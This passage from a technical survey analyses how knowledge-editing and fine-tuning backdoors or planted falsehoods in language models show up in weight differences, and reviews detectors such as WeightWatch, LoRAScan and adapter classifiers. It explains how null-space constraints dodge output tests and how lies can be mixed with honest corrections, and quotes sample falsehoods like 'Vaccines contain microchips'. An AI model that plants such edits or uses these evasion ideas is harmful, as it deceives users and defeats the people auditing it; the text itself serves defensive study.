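| BadEdit | Second MLP matrix in two or three layers | Word or phrase | At most 30 | Number of weights changed, no singular values |
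| Concept-ROT | Second MLP matrix in one layer | Concept | 1 | None |
| MEGen | Second MLP matrix in five layers | Word, together with the word before it | At most 5 to 30, and about 1 if the examples share a key | None |
| JailbreakEdit | MLP weights | Token | 1 if it uses a single averaged key | None among its stated findings |
| DualEdit | Second MLP matrix | Token | 1 | None among its metrics |
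| SteerEdit | Second MLP matrix in each edited layer | Token | 1 | None among its metrics |

DualEdit and SteerEdit both have a figure of 1, but for different reasons. DualEdit averages the keys from about ten texts into one, as Concept-ROT does. SteerEdit keeps its trigger keys separate but uses the same target output shift for all of them, so every column of the weight change points in the same direction.

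The JailbreakEdit and DualEdit papers each describe their attack as a single parameter edit. This means one editing operation, which can still change every entry of a large matrix.

### Why protecting ordinary inputs doesn't shrink the difference

All these methods try to leave the model's behavior on ordinary text unchanged. The algebra suggests that an edit with fewer side effects is larger, and so easier to find by subtracting the original weights from the edited ones.

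This example reuses the key (3, 4) and the residual (0, 5), and assumes that ordinary text mostly uses the first of the two directions. An edit can ignore this, use the first direction less (as ROME does through C), or avoid it completely (as a null-space constraint requires). The middle row below uses the earlier covariance matrix with 4 and 1 on its diagonal. All three edits add exactly 5 for the trigger key.

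| Protection | Second row of the change | Amount added for the ordinary key (4, 0) | Norm of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.60, 0.80) | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| Least squares | (0.21, 1.10) | 0.82 | 1.11 |
| Null space | (0, 1.25) | 0 | 1.25 |

As the side effect falls from 2.40 to zero, the weight change grows by a quarter.

The same holds in any number of dimensions. Split the trigger key k into a part that lies among the ordinary keys and a part, k⊥, at right angles to all of them. Under a null-space constraint, only k⊥ can produce the shift the attacker wants. The smallest change that produces it has norm ‖r‖ / ‖k⊥‖, compared with ‖r‖ / ‖k‖ without the constraint. Since k⊥ can't be longer than k, the constrained change is at least as large, with equality only if the trigger key was already at right angles to the ordinary keys. Yin and colleagues include a penalty on the size of the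 change in their formula, which can make the change smaller but also weakens the response to the trigger.

The change is also no less concentrated. All three edits in the table have rank one, so one singular value accounts for the whole change. The constraint affects only the direction of the row and doesn't spread the edit over more matrices.

A null-space constraint helps an attacker evade output tests, because those tests depend on how the change acts on ordinary keys. But subtracting the base model's weights requires no inputs, so the defender sees the full change. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) interprets each right singular vector of the weight difference as an input pattern, the matching left singular vector as what the layer writes when that pattern is present, and the singular value as the gain. A backdoor should therefore appear as a large singular value. For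 the same response to the trigger, the constraint either leaves that value unchanged or increases it.

The constraint might even make an edit easier to recognize. Gradient training changes this matrix by adding products of error signals and the keys of the training texts, so the rows of a benign change should lie mostly along directions that text uses. A large change that barely affects ordinary keys would look unusual by comparison. This prediction follows from the formulas, but neither Yin and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues include such a comparison in their metrics. Low rank alone is weaker evidence of an attack, because benign fine-tuning with LoRA also makes a low-rank change to each matrix it adapts.

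## What does a planted false claim or bias leave, and does it differ from an honest correction?

A backdoor depends on a trigger that ordinary users are unlikely to type, but someone who plants a false claim usually wants it to appear whenever anyone asks about its subject. This makes the edit simpler than a backdoor and much closer to the routine corrections that researchers developed knowledge editing to make.

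In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) proposed treating knowledge editing as a security threat, which they called an "editing attack". They built a dataset, EDITATTACK, to measure how well such attacks work.

### The EDITATTACK experiments

The dataset contains 868 commonsense falsehoods, such as "Vaccines contain microchips", 100 long-tail falsehoods, which use rare technical terms, such as "Osteoblasts impede myelination", and 127 biased sentences. Chen and colleagues generated the falsehoods with jailbreak prompts on ChatGPT-3.5, then used human reviewers and stronger models to help select the misleading ones. The experiments used 100 of the commonsense falsehoods and all the long-tail falsehoods and biased sentences.

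Three scores measure how well an edit works. Efficacy is the share of direct questions, such as "What do vaccines contain?", that get the planted answer. Generalization is the same share for reworded questions, and portability is the share for questions that use another name for the subject, such as "What do immunizations contain?"

The tests covered five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama3-8b, two versions of Mistral-7b, Alpaca-7b and Vicuna-7b) and three editing methods. One was ROME. Another was fine-tuning restricted to a single layer, with early stopping. The third, in-context editing, just puts the false statement in the prompt. These are the results for Llama3-8b, in percentages:

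| Method | Falsehoods | Efficacy | Generalization | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Commonsense | 90 | 70 | 72 |
| ROME | Long-tail | 52 | 47 | 29 |
| One-layer fine-tuning | Commonsense | 88 | 72 | 86 |
| One-layer fine-tuning | Long-tail | 67 | 62 | 62 |
| In-context editing | Commonsense | 76 | 65 | 66 |
| In-context editing | Long-tail | 60 | 61 | 33 |

Before any edit, the model gave the planted answer to at most 10 percent of the questions in each group, so the edits caused most of these answers.

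Chen and colleagues' conclusion that commonsense falsehoods are easier to plant than long-tail ones holds for Llama3-8b but is less clear for the other models. ROME had higher efficacy with long-tail falsehoods in Alpaca-7b (53 percent against 45) and Vicuna-7b (80 against 75). Of ROME's three scores, only portability was higher for commonsense falsehoods in all five models.

The test questions may explain part of that gap. "Immunizations" is a fair substitute for "vaccines", but the portability question about tachyons is what "hypothetical particles" decay into, and that phrase could refer to many other things. ROME reads its key from the last token of the subject, and the key for "particles" here may have little in common with the key for "tachyons". But in-context editing uses no key, and its portability also halved, from 66 to 33 percent, so the vagueness of the questions is probably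 part of the problem.

### What each method leaves in the weights

EDITATTACK measures only what the models say, but the editing methods determine much of what a defender would find in the weights.

A planted false claim leaves about the simplest trace an editing attack can leave. ROME plants a false claim about one subject with one key and one value, so the edit is a rank-one change to a single matrix. In Llama3-8b, a column of 4,096 numbers and a row of 14,336 describe the whole change. By comparison, a BadEdit trigger needs many keys and can leave up to 30 directions in each edited matrix.

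The single key represents the subject and contains little information about the claim. In the sentence "Vaccines contain microchips", the model processes "Vaccines" before it reaches "contain", so the key can't depend on the verb. The edit therefore adds the same shift to the layer's output at "Vaccines" whether the sentence goes on to say what vaccines contain or who invented them. Whether the shift affects the answer depends on later layers. A defender examining the weight difference would therefore look to the row for the subject, vaccines, and to the column for any information about microchips.

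One-layer fine-tuning also confines the change to one place, but the change has a different shape. Suppose the trained weights are the second MLP matrix. For each token in a sentence, a gradient step adds the outer product of an error vector and that token's key. The earlier layers stay fixed, so the keys are the same at every step. Plain gradient descent on a ten-token sentence therefore can't produce a change of rank higher than ten, however many steps it takes.

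Chen and colleagues used Adam, an optimizer that divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's size. This rescaling need not preserve a low rank, so the difference could have a long tail of smaller singular values. It also affects the size of the change. Adam's first step moves nearly every entry with a nonzero gradient by about the learning rate. Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, set that rate to 0.0005 when they fine-tuned one MLP matrix of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. At that rate, one Adam step on a matrix of 58.7 million weights would produce a difference with a Frobenius norm of about 3.8:

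0.0005 × √58,700,000 ≈ 3.8

In-context editing changes no weights, so the checkpoint's checksum still matches the base model's. The attacker must control the text that the model receives, and the attack can't spread through a shared checkpoint. In-context editing was generally the most effective of the three methods in the EDITATTACK results, but its high scores are evidence that models accept claims in their prompts and have no bearing on poisoned weights.

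### How one biased sentence affected unrelated answers

The biased sentences come from BBQ, a set of questions about social bias. Chen and colleagues took situations that don't contain enough information to answer the question, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. In one example, a girl and a boy are new to a math class, and the question is whether the girl or the boy does poorly in math.

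After a ROME edit, Llama3-8b gave the planted answer to 23 of the 25 direct gender questions (92 percent), up from 11 (44 percent), and to all 27 race questions, up from 4 (14.8 percent).

Chen and colleagues also tested whether planting one type of bias increases others. For each of five types (gender, race, religion, sexual orientation and disability), they planted five sentences, one at a time, and tested the edited models on questions about all five types. ROME and one-layer fine-tuning raised the bias scores well beyond the planted subject. For example, a sentence about gender, planted in Llama3-8b with ROME, also raised the average scores for race, religion and sexual orientation. In-context editing had far less effect.

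The evidence doesn't support their claim that the effect on fairness is catastrophic. The results depended heavily on which sentence they planted. For gender sentences tested on race questions, the standard deviation across the five edits was 11.6 points with ROME and 21.8 with fine-tuning. Many of the reported deviations also exactly match what a test with about 25 questions per type would produce. If the test was that small, one changed answer would move a score by 4 points.

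The scoring raises a larger doubt. The automatic judge counted every answer as biased unless it said the question had no definite answer. A model that said the boy was bad at math would therefore score as badly as one that said the girl was. An edit that made the model more likely to pick an answer would raise the bias score without teaching it any stereotype.

The ROME formula suggests one way this could happen. The subject of the edit is a generic description, such as "poor performer in math", and its key probably overlaps with the keys for other descriptions of people. Those descriptions would then receive part of the shift away from "unknown" and toward a definite answer. An edit with an equally generic subject and a harmless answer would be a useful control. If it raised the bias scores just as much, the spillover would be a side effect of editing and not a sign of malice.

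### A lie and a correction have the same form

The ROME update depends on the current weights, the covariance of ordinary keys, one key and one value. Nothing in it represents whether the new claim is true.

Take the earlier two-dimensional example, with the key (3, 4) and a covariance equal to the identity. Suppose that an honest correction needs the residual (0, 5), and a lie about the same subject needs (5, 0). The two changes are:

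| Edit | First row of the change | Second row of the change | Rank | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 |
| Lie | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |

An edit that plants a false claim and one that makes an honest correction have the same singular values and row direction. They differ only in their column direction, which determines the output, so a defender would have to know what those output directions mean to tell which edit is false.

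The size of an edit is a poor guide to intent, at least without measurements that compare true and false edits to similar subjects, which Chen and colleagues do not report. An edit might need a longer residual, and so a larger change to the weights, if it has to overturn something the model has learned thoroughly. This applies to corrections of outdated facts as well as to lies, and a lie about an obscure subject may need only a small change.

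The usual tests of editing methods don't distinguish a planted false claim from an honest correction either, because a well-made false edit can score as highly as a well-made correction on all of them. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), researchers have traditionally evaluated whether an edit works on its own prompt, carries over to paraphrases and leaves unrelated answers alone.

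Chen and colleagues did compare malicious edits with honest ones, though only through the models' general abilities. They gave Llama3-8b one edit at a time and averaged the results over five edits of each kind. The honest edits corrected hallucinations, meaning false statements that the model made of its own accord. These are the accuracy figures for ROME, in percentages:

| Model | BoolQ | NaturalQuestions | GSM8K | NLI |
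|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 62.40 | 35.81 | 99.60 | 85.00 |
| Planted falsehood | 61.12 | 35.24 | 99.56 | 84.96 |
| Planted bias | 61.96 | 35.88 | 99.56 | 85.36 |
| Honest correction | 59.92 | 35.88 | 99.44 | 84.80 |

BoolQ and NaturalQuestions test general knowledge, GSM8K tests arithmetic word problems, and NLI tests whether one sentence follows from another. The largest drop in the table, 2.48 points on BoolQ, followed the honest corrections. The standard deviation across the five edits was 1.68 points, so this drop is not evidence that corrections do more damage, but it also gives a defender no way to pick out the malicious models. The GSM8K scores deserve little weight, since 99.6 percent is implausibly high for a model of this size and generation.

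From these figures, Chen and colleagues infer that ordinary users would struggle to tell edited models from unedited ones, or malicious edits from honest ones. This holds for users who run general benchmarks, but not for someone with the original weights. Li and colleagues call it trivial to detect changes to a model by comparing it with the original, but they add that it is difficult to identify the type of edit from the weights alone. The formula implies the same limit, because subtracting the original weights reveals an edit but not why someone made it.

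### Which behavior might separate true edits from false ones?

*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark of malicious edits assembled from several existing datasets, including EDITATTACK. ROME again worked well, raising the share of simple questions that drew the planted answer from 21.97 to 99.11 percent in Llama3-8B and from 21.21 to 99.35 percent in Qwen2.5-7B.

Like Chen and colleagues, Mao and colleagues found that scores on general benchmarks barely changed. When they planted falsehoods in Llama3-8B with ROME, its accuracy fell from 62.20 to 61.10 percent on BoolQ and from 85.20 to 83.90 percent on NLI. Their figures for biased edits to this model match those of Chen and colleagues to the second decimal place, including the standard deviations, so they are not independent confirmation.

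They also measured locality, the share of answers that stay the same on questions the edit should not affect. After ROME edits, it was 41.72 percent for Llama3-8B and 50.34 percent for Mistral-7B, so about half or more of those answers changed. An edit that looks harmless on BoolQ can evidently change many answers elsewhere. A shift that depends on the subject rather than the question would have this effect if many of the locality questions concern the same or similar subjects. But honest edits made with the same formula should cause the same kind of disturbance, so low locality is a sign of editing in general.

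The benchmark also allows a nearly direct comparison of false and true edits, because one part, MQuAKE-CF, uses invented facts and another, MQuAKE-T, uses real changes in the world. After ROME edits, Llama3-8B recalled the individual edited facts 100 percent of the time in both parts. On questions that require several facts in sequence, such as asking for the head of state of the country where someone was born, it reached the right final answer 45.61 percent of the time after the real updates and 20.96 percent of the time after the invented ones.

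Mao and colleagues suggest that models absorb plausible updates more readily than counterfactual ones. If so, a defender might detect a planted false claim because the model repeats it but fails to draw its consequences. But the questions that test true updates are easier. About 76 percent of them (MQuAKE-T) need only two steps, compared with 38 percent of those that test counterfactual edits (MQuAKE-CF). This must explain some of the gap in results, and even after true updates, models failed more than half of the longer questions. A defender who treated such failures as proof of malice would wrongly accuse many people who had only updated their models.

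Work on the internals of edited models also points to a common trace. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single mask on 3,000 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL and tested it on 1,700 others. The mask sets a fixed 10 percent of the weights in the edited matrix to zero. With it applied, the model went back to preferring the original answer over the planted one for 82 percent of the unseen edits. The mask for Llama 3.2 also zeroed 10 percent of the weights and reversed 79 percent of the unseen edits. The mask for Qwen2.5 reversed 68 percent but had to zero 15.3 percent of the weights.

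One mask could not do this if every fact left a trace in entirely different places. Holmov and colleagues argue that ROME edits of all kinds rely on an amplified signal that gets too much attention in later layers. But all their edits came from CounterFact, a dataset of false statements. The result shows that false edits about different subjects have much in common. The formula gives good reason to expect the same of corrections, but this experiment didn't test them.

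### Where intent can show

A backdoor's key is stronger evidence of malice than the key of a planted false claim. An honest maintainer has little reason to tie an answer to the nonsense word "tq", so a defender who recovered that key would have good grounds for suspicion. The key of a false claim is an ordinary subject, such as vaccines, and an honest editor might also have good reason to change what the model says about it. The defender then has to look for evidence of malice in the new answer by checking it against the facts.

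Whether an edit is suspicious also depends on what the publisher said about the model. If a company announces that it has updated the model's answer about who a country's head of state is, and the release contains exactly that edit, nothing is suspicious. An unannounced edit about vaccines calls for an explanation even if the new claim is true. Both judgments require knowing what the edit was about, but neither requires a special pattern in the weights.

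Li and colleagues assume an attacker who mixes lies with some honest corrections as cover, which can make the lies harder to identify. If someone inserts nine corrections and one lie with MEMIT, the change to each edited matrix has a rank of up to ten, and its singular vectors need not correspond to the ten separate facts. A defender could therefore find the change and still not know which part of it encodes the lie.

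*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to undo some edits while keeping others. The method starts from a list of subjects and relations that someone has already confirmed as edited and selected for removal, so it doesn't decide which edits are harmful.

### Classifiers that look for edited facts

Several teams have tried to produce such lists by training classifiers on what a model computes when it answers a question. In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used two kinds of evidence. One is the hidden state, the vector the model computes at the last token of the question. The other is the probabilities the model gives to the 1,000 most likely next tokens.

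The researchers edited GPT2-XL and GPT-J with four methods, including ROME and MEMIT, using true statements from the zsRE dataset and false ones from CounterFact. They kept only the edits that worked, then trained a simple classifier on 126 facts, half of them edited. The scores below are F1 percentages, which combine precision (the share of flagged facts that were edited) with recall (the share of edited facts that the classifier flags).

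| Model and method | True edits (zsRE) | False edits (CounterFact) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| GPT2-XL, ROME | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 74.2 | 74.5 |

As a control, Youssef and colleagues trained the same classifier on the same facts in the unedited models. It scored between 46.2 and 49.8 percent, no better than chance, so the difference came from the edits rather than the choice of facts. Hidden states from before the edited layer did not help detect ROME edits, which became detectable at that layer or shortly after it. The edits also made the models unusually confident. In GPT-J, ROME made the probabilities of the most likely next tokens much higher than they were for unedited facts.

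In a harder test, Youssef and colleagues trained the classifier on true edits to GPT-J and tested it on false edits to GPT-JT, an instruction-tuned version of the same model. For edits made with ROME, the F1 score was 89.6 percent. Training on false edits and testing on true ones gave 82.7 percent. The classifier evidently detects editing itself, so it flags both false claims and honest corrections.

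The classifier's errors would be a serious problem in practice, because half the facts in the test sets were edited, a far larger share than in a real model. For false ROME edits to GPT-J, the reported precision of 91.2 percent and recall of 90.2 percent imply that it wrongly flagged about 8.7 percent of unedited facts. In a list of 1,000 facts with a single edit, it would probably catch the edit but also raise about 87 false alarms. For true edits, where it performed best, it would still raise about 14.

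Edited facts are also harder to distinguish from unedited facts that share the same answer. When Youssef and colleagues tested such pairs, for example a planted claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin and a real fact whose answer is Berlin, the F1 score for detecting MEMIT edits to GPT-J fell from 88.7 to 71.3 percent.

Li and colleagues also tried to identify the type of edit. Their classifiers sort questions into six groups: honest fact updates, misinformation, offensive content, harmful advice, bias and unedited knowledge. They tested four models and three editing methods, which did not include ROME. One method fine-tunes a single MLP matrix, another adds a separate store of keys and values, and the third retrains part of a layer. The average F1 score across 92 trials was 74.5 percent.

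Much of the score may come from the wording of the questions and answers, which would limit its value as evidence that malice is detectable. A reader can often recognize a bigoted answer without knowing anything about the model. For fine-tuned edits to Qwen2.5-7B, a classifier that used only the question and the answer scored 82.1 percent, the highest of the eight and ahead of every classifier that used hidden states or probabilities.

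The third method had no effect on GPT2-XL, which gave the planted answer 1.4 percent of the time before and after editing, yet a classifier that used hidden states still scored 80.9 percent. Li and colleagues take this to mean that even failed edits leave traces. A simpler explanation is that the classifier learned to sort the questions by topic, since the questions for the honest updates are about named people and things, while most of the malicious items came from a collection of harmful text. Training the same classifiers on an unedited model, as in the control for GPT2-XL and GPT-J described above, would distinguish between the two explanations.

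The classifiers also did badly on unedited models, with F1 scores from 0.5 to 33.1 percent. These scores exaggerate the failure somewhat, because they average over several groups when only "unedited" could be right, but Li and colleagues themselves report a high error rate in this case. This case matters most for someone screening public checkpoints, since most of them are presumably free of malicious edits.

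In tests on GPT2-XL, Mao and colleagues found that classifiers detected ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy when trained on each method, but performed poorly on methods they had not been trained on. Youssef and colleagues also assumed that the defender knows which method the attacker used.

All of these classifiers need questions to work on. A defender who already suspects the model's answers about vaccines can test them, but can't practically list every fact an attacker might have changed. Without such a list, the defender has to recover the subject or the planted answer from the weights.

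## What does a fine-tuning backdoor leave by comparison?

The older way to plant a backdoor is to fine-tune the model on poisoned examples that pair the trigger with the attacker's chosen answer. The resulting model can behave identically to an edited one, but its weights differ because an editor solves for one change to a few matrices, while training makes thousands of small changes, usually in every layer.

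### How full fine-tuning spreads the change

As in one-layer fine-tuning, gradient descent adds products of an error vector and a key, and a ROME edit has the same form. With the earlier key (3, 4) and residual (0, 5), one step of the right size gives exactly the ROME edit, with rows (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). More generally, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) prove in *Watch the Weights* that if gradient descent trains a matrix on a single fixed input, the total change has rank one however many steps it takes.

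Real training uses many inputs, so suppose the data also contains an ordinary text with the key (4, −3) and the residual (5, 0). Fitting both texts adds a matrix with rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) to the weights. This change has rank two, and both of its singular values are 1. Because they are equal, the singular vectors are not unique, and (3, 4) can't be identified as the trigger's key from the change alone. Ordinary training can therefore obscure a backdoor if the two changes are about equally strong.

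Fine-tuning on 120,000 news articles produces millions of keys, far more than the few thousand dimensions of any one matrix, so the weight difference will normally have full rank. The earlier layers also change during training, so the same text produces slightly different keys over time. Adam's rescaling also moves entries with small gradients almost as far as the rest. Fine-tuning therefore changes nearly every weight in the model by a small amount.

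### Low-rank changes in many matrices

LoRA freezes each original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, give the adapted output for an input h as:

y = Wh + (α/r) BAh

A LoRA adapter consists of a matrix A with r rows and a matrix B with r columns, and α sets its scale. Merging the adapter into the model adds (α/r)BA to the weight matrix W, so the weight difference has rank at most r. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), holding α constant may lead LoRA to low-rank solutions even when r is large.

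A benign adapter with r = 16 falls between ROME's rank of one and BadEdit's ceiling of 30, so rank alone doesn't identify an editing attack. The number of altered matrices is a better clue. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports experiments on Qwen 2.5 1.5B in which each adapter changed seven matrices in each of 28 layers. That makes 196 matrices and, at rank 16, up to 3,136 directions, compared with three matrices and at most 90 directions for BadEdit.

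An honest publisher can also train only part of a model, so a change confined to a few layers doesn't prove an edit either. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) applied LoRA to a single layer by default, for both clean and poisoned adapters. Those adapters changed attention matrices, whereas the editing attacks described earlier change the second MLP matrix. A low-rank change to that matrix in one to five layers, with the rest of the model untouched, would be unusual for a fine-tune.

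Ordinary fine-tuning can add new directions to the weights, so they are not suspicious in themselves. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA gives a matrix more "intruder dimensions", strong singular vectors unlike any in the original, than full fine-tuning does. They begin to disappear as the adapter's rank rises.

### The same backdoor, trained and edited

Wang and colleagues made the closest thing to a matched comparison in November 2026. They planted the same backdoor in Qwen2.5-0.5B by knowledge editing and by fine-tuning, and tested every version on the same articles. The model sorted AG News stories by topic, and the backdoor was meant to make it answer "Sports" whenever a story ended with the word "flag". They measured attack success on 1,710 non-sports stories with the trigger, and counted how often the model wrongly answered "Sports" on 3,990 non-sports stories without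 it.

GPT-6 Astra wrote the edits. It could inspect the weights and vocabulary, but it had no task data and could not run the model or compute gradients. All figures below are percentages.

| Version | Compared with | Weights changed | Clean accuracy | "Sports" with trigger | "Sports" without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tune, clean | Base model | Over 99.99 | 94.79 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
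| LoRA, clean | Base model | 69.16 | 95.35 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Full fine-tune, poisoned | Clean full fine-tune | 99.84 | 94.02 | 100 | 1.25 |
| LoRA, poisoned | Clean LoRA model | 96.66 | 94.86 | 100 | 0.38 |
| Edit of the base model | Base model | 0.07 | 73.40 | 100 | 1.55 |
| Edit of the clean full fine-tune | Clean full fine-tune | 0.02 | 94.50 | 100 | 0.95 |
| Edit of the clean LoRA model | Clean LoRA model | 0.11 | 95.16 | 100 | 0.48 |

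Training changes at least several hundred times as many weights as editing does, so the count of changed weights distinguishes the two. It doesn't distinguish poisoned training from clean training, since a clean full fine-tune also changes nearly all the weights. The gap between the two LoRA figures, 69 and 97 percent, is probably due to the setup. More than a quarter of this model's weights are in its embedding table, which LoRA usually leaves unchanged, so a clean run should change about 69 percent. A run that changes 97 percent must also change embedding weights, which poisoned examples alone would not cause.

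Wang and colleagues compared each attacked model with the model it started from, but a defender usually has only the public base model. Compared with the base model, the edited full fine-tune would differ in nearly every weight, and its 119,300 edited weights would be mixed in with about 494 million others. Of the three edits, only the one made to the base model would look sparse to this defender.

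The count also doesn't reflect the size of each change, so a weight that moves by a millionth counts as much as one that doubles. It is a poor indicator of whether an attack works. GPT-5.6 Sol changed 1.36 million weights and Tencent Hy4 changed 11.3 million when asked to make the same edit to the full fine-tune, but neither noticeably raised the attack success rate. In a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, GPT-6 Astra needed to change only six weights.

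These results don't apply directly to BadEdit, whose formula changes every entry of two or three MLP matrices. A language model making the edit can change weights anywhere. In one exploratory edit by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the changes were spread over several parts of the edited model and were most concentrated in the last attention module. Wang and colleagues report how many weights changed but not the rank or singular values of the changes, and they didn't test any detectors.

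### Monitoring the directions that training added

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, uses the directions of the weight difference instead of its extent. It subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's for the attention output matrix and the second MLP matrix in each layer, computes the singular vectors of each difference, and keeps the 20 strongest output directions from each matrix.

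WeightWatch monitors the model while it runs. For each direction, it records the highest and lowest cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors align) with the model's activations on ordinary conversations. It flags any later input whose similarity falls outside this range. If it monitors t directions, the false-positive rate on the nth conversation is at most about 2t/n, because a new ordinary conversation is no more likely than any earlier one to have the highest or lowest similarity for a direction.

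Zhong and Raghunathan tested it on chat models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. Some models came from the *BackdoorLLM* benchmark, some came from a competition in which the human feedback used for reinforcement learning was poisoned, and some they made themselves by full fine-tuning.

| Training method | Trigger | Triggered completions flagged | False positives on ordinary chats |
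|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One string | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three strings together | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any of several strings | 66.67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One string | 98.59% | 0.97% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two strings together | 56.43% | 1.04% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two strings | 72.59% | 1.04% |
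| Poisoned feedback | One string | 99.81% | 0.70% |

The method worked better on LoRA models than on full fine-tunes, as the algebra would suggest, because a LoRA difference has few directions among which a backdoor could be missed. But the averages for full fine-tuning understate the detection rate because they include checkpoints from steps 100 and 200, and Zhong and Raghunathan say the backdoors took hold at around step 250. With only the later checkpoints included, the detection rate rises from 56 to 72 percent for the paired strings and from 73 to 80 percent for the alternative strings, though it still ranged from 17 to 100 percent. The false-positive rates are also averages, and four of the 35 full fine-tuning checkpoints exceeded the 1.2 percent ceiling given in the abstract.

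Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the one weak LoRA result to its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary chats. Their replication supports this only weakly, because using three rare strings as triggers raised the share of flagged completions from 66.67 to 69.70 percent.

The backdoor's direction isn't necessarily the strongest. In one of the poisoned-feedback models, the direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix. A ROME edit leaves a single direction, so this problem arises only if someone has also fine-tuned the model. None of the test models had been made by knowledge editing, so the method's performance on edits is unknown.

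WeightWatch needs both the base weights and the activations at inference time. It can stop a triggered request, but it doesn't determine whether a model is poisoned before use. LoRAScan has the same limit. It measures the output of A, the first of the two LoRA matrices, and rejects a prompt if that output spikes at a few token positions. On 75 adapters from *BackdoorLLM*, it rejected 98.49 percent of triggered prompts. Obidov and colleagues got better results by monitoring only the 5 percent or so of adapted matrices that responded most steadily to clean prompts than by monitoring all of them. A trained backdoor can thus produce a localized signal even when the weight changes are spread throughout the model.

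### Classifying a model from weight statistics

Another approach is to judge the whole model without running it. Its largest test came from TrojAI, a program that the US intelligence research agency IARPA launched in 2019 to detect hidden backdoors. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes detectors that reduce each weight matrix to simple statistics, such as its mean, extremes, norms and singular values. A classifier is then trained on these statistics from models already labeled clean or poisoned.

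The results depended heavily on the task. Reese and colleagues report them as AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random poisoned model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One such detector reached 0.99 on two sets of malware classifiers and 0.95 on a set of language-processing models, but only 0.75 on object detectors and 0.72 on a third set of malware classifiers. It sometimes gave wrong answers with high confidence.

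A simpler detector applied logistic regression to the weights themselves. On question-answering models, it reached 0.97 when the researchers first subtracted a reference model's weights and 0.90 when they did not, so subtraction helped here too, even though the classifier had labeled examples to learn from. On one set of object-detection models, the same method was close to chance with or without subtraction.

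Detection got worse as models grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more room to spread a backdoor over many subtle changes, but they warn that the comparison has confounders. Larger models also yield more statistics, so a classifier needs more labeled models to avoid overfitting. Training hundreds of clean and poisoned copies takes little compute for a small image network but a great deal for a model with billions of parameters. The report concludes that weight analysis works best on smaller models when reference sets are available, and that searching for the trigger itself was arguably more successful in the program's competitive rounds.

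A narrower test looks for a "trojan signature". In 2021, Fields and colleagues found that in poisoned image classifiers, the final-layer weights for the attacker's chosen class were generally higher than those for the other classes. A defender could see the difference by plotting the two sets of weights, without needing any inputs or the original model.

The signature didn't appear in language models that classify computer code. In *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024) examined poisoned versions of CodeBERT, PLBART, CodeT5 and CodeT5+. The attacks made the models call vulnerable code safe, or treat unrelated snippets as copies of each other. Most of the attacks succeeded more than 80 percent of the time, yet the two classes' weights showed no sideways shift. Hussain and colleagues then froze everything except the final classifier, which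 should have forced the backdoor into the weights they were examining, but they saw no major shift there either.

They judged the distributions by eye, so a more sensitive statistic might have found something. They suggest that the models' larger size and the subtlety of the triggers explain the difference from image classifiers, but they didn't test these explanations separately. The test would be a poor fit for editing attacks anyway, because BadEdit and its successors don't modify the final layer.

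### Detectors for poisoned LoRA adapters

LoRA adapters are a more promising place to look for backdoors because many publishers distribute them as separate files. The adapter file already contains the weight difference, so the defender doesn't have to subtract the base model's weights. *PEFTGuard* (2024) trained a neural network on raw adapter weights and correctly classified 98.33 to 100 percent of adapters across several attacks on Llama-2-7B.

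Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues replaced each adapter's raw weights with 20 numbers, five for each of four attention matrices in one layer. The five are the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, the largest singular value's share of the sum of all singular values, the entropy of the singular values (low when a few dominate) and the kurtosis of the entries (high when a few are extreme). They trained separate logistic regressions for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, each on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. None made an error when tested on 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters.

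Each model had only 50 clean test adapters, so the actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 6 percent despite that perfect score. The test attacks also used the same two types of trigger as the training attacks, the token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:".

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the size of an adapter's weight changes was the weakest sign of poisoning and that their concentration was a stronger one. Lelle found nearly the opposite. Concentration was close to useless, while the norms of the changes perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones. The best single statistic was how much the norm varied across the 196 matrices. Average norms were only 1.9 to 2.9 percent higher in the poisoned adapters' MLP matrices and 0.4 to 1.4 percent higher in their attention matrices.

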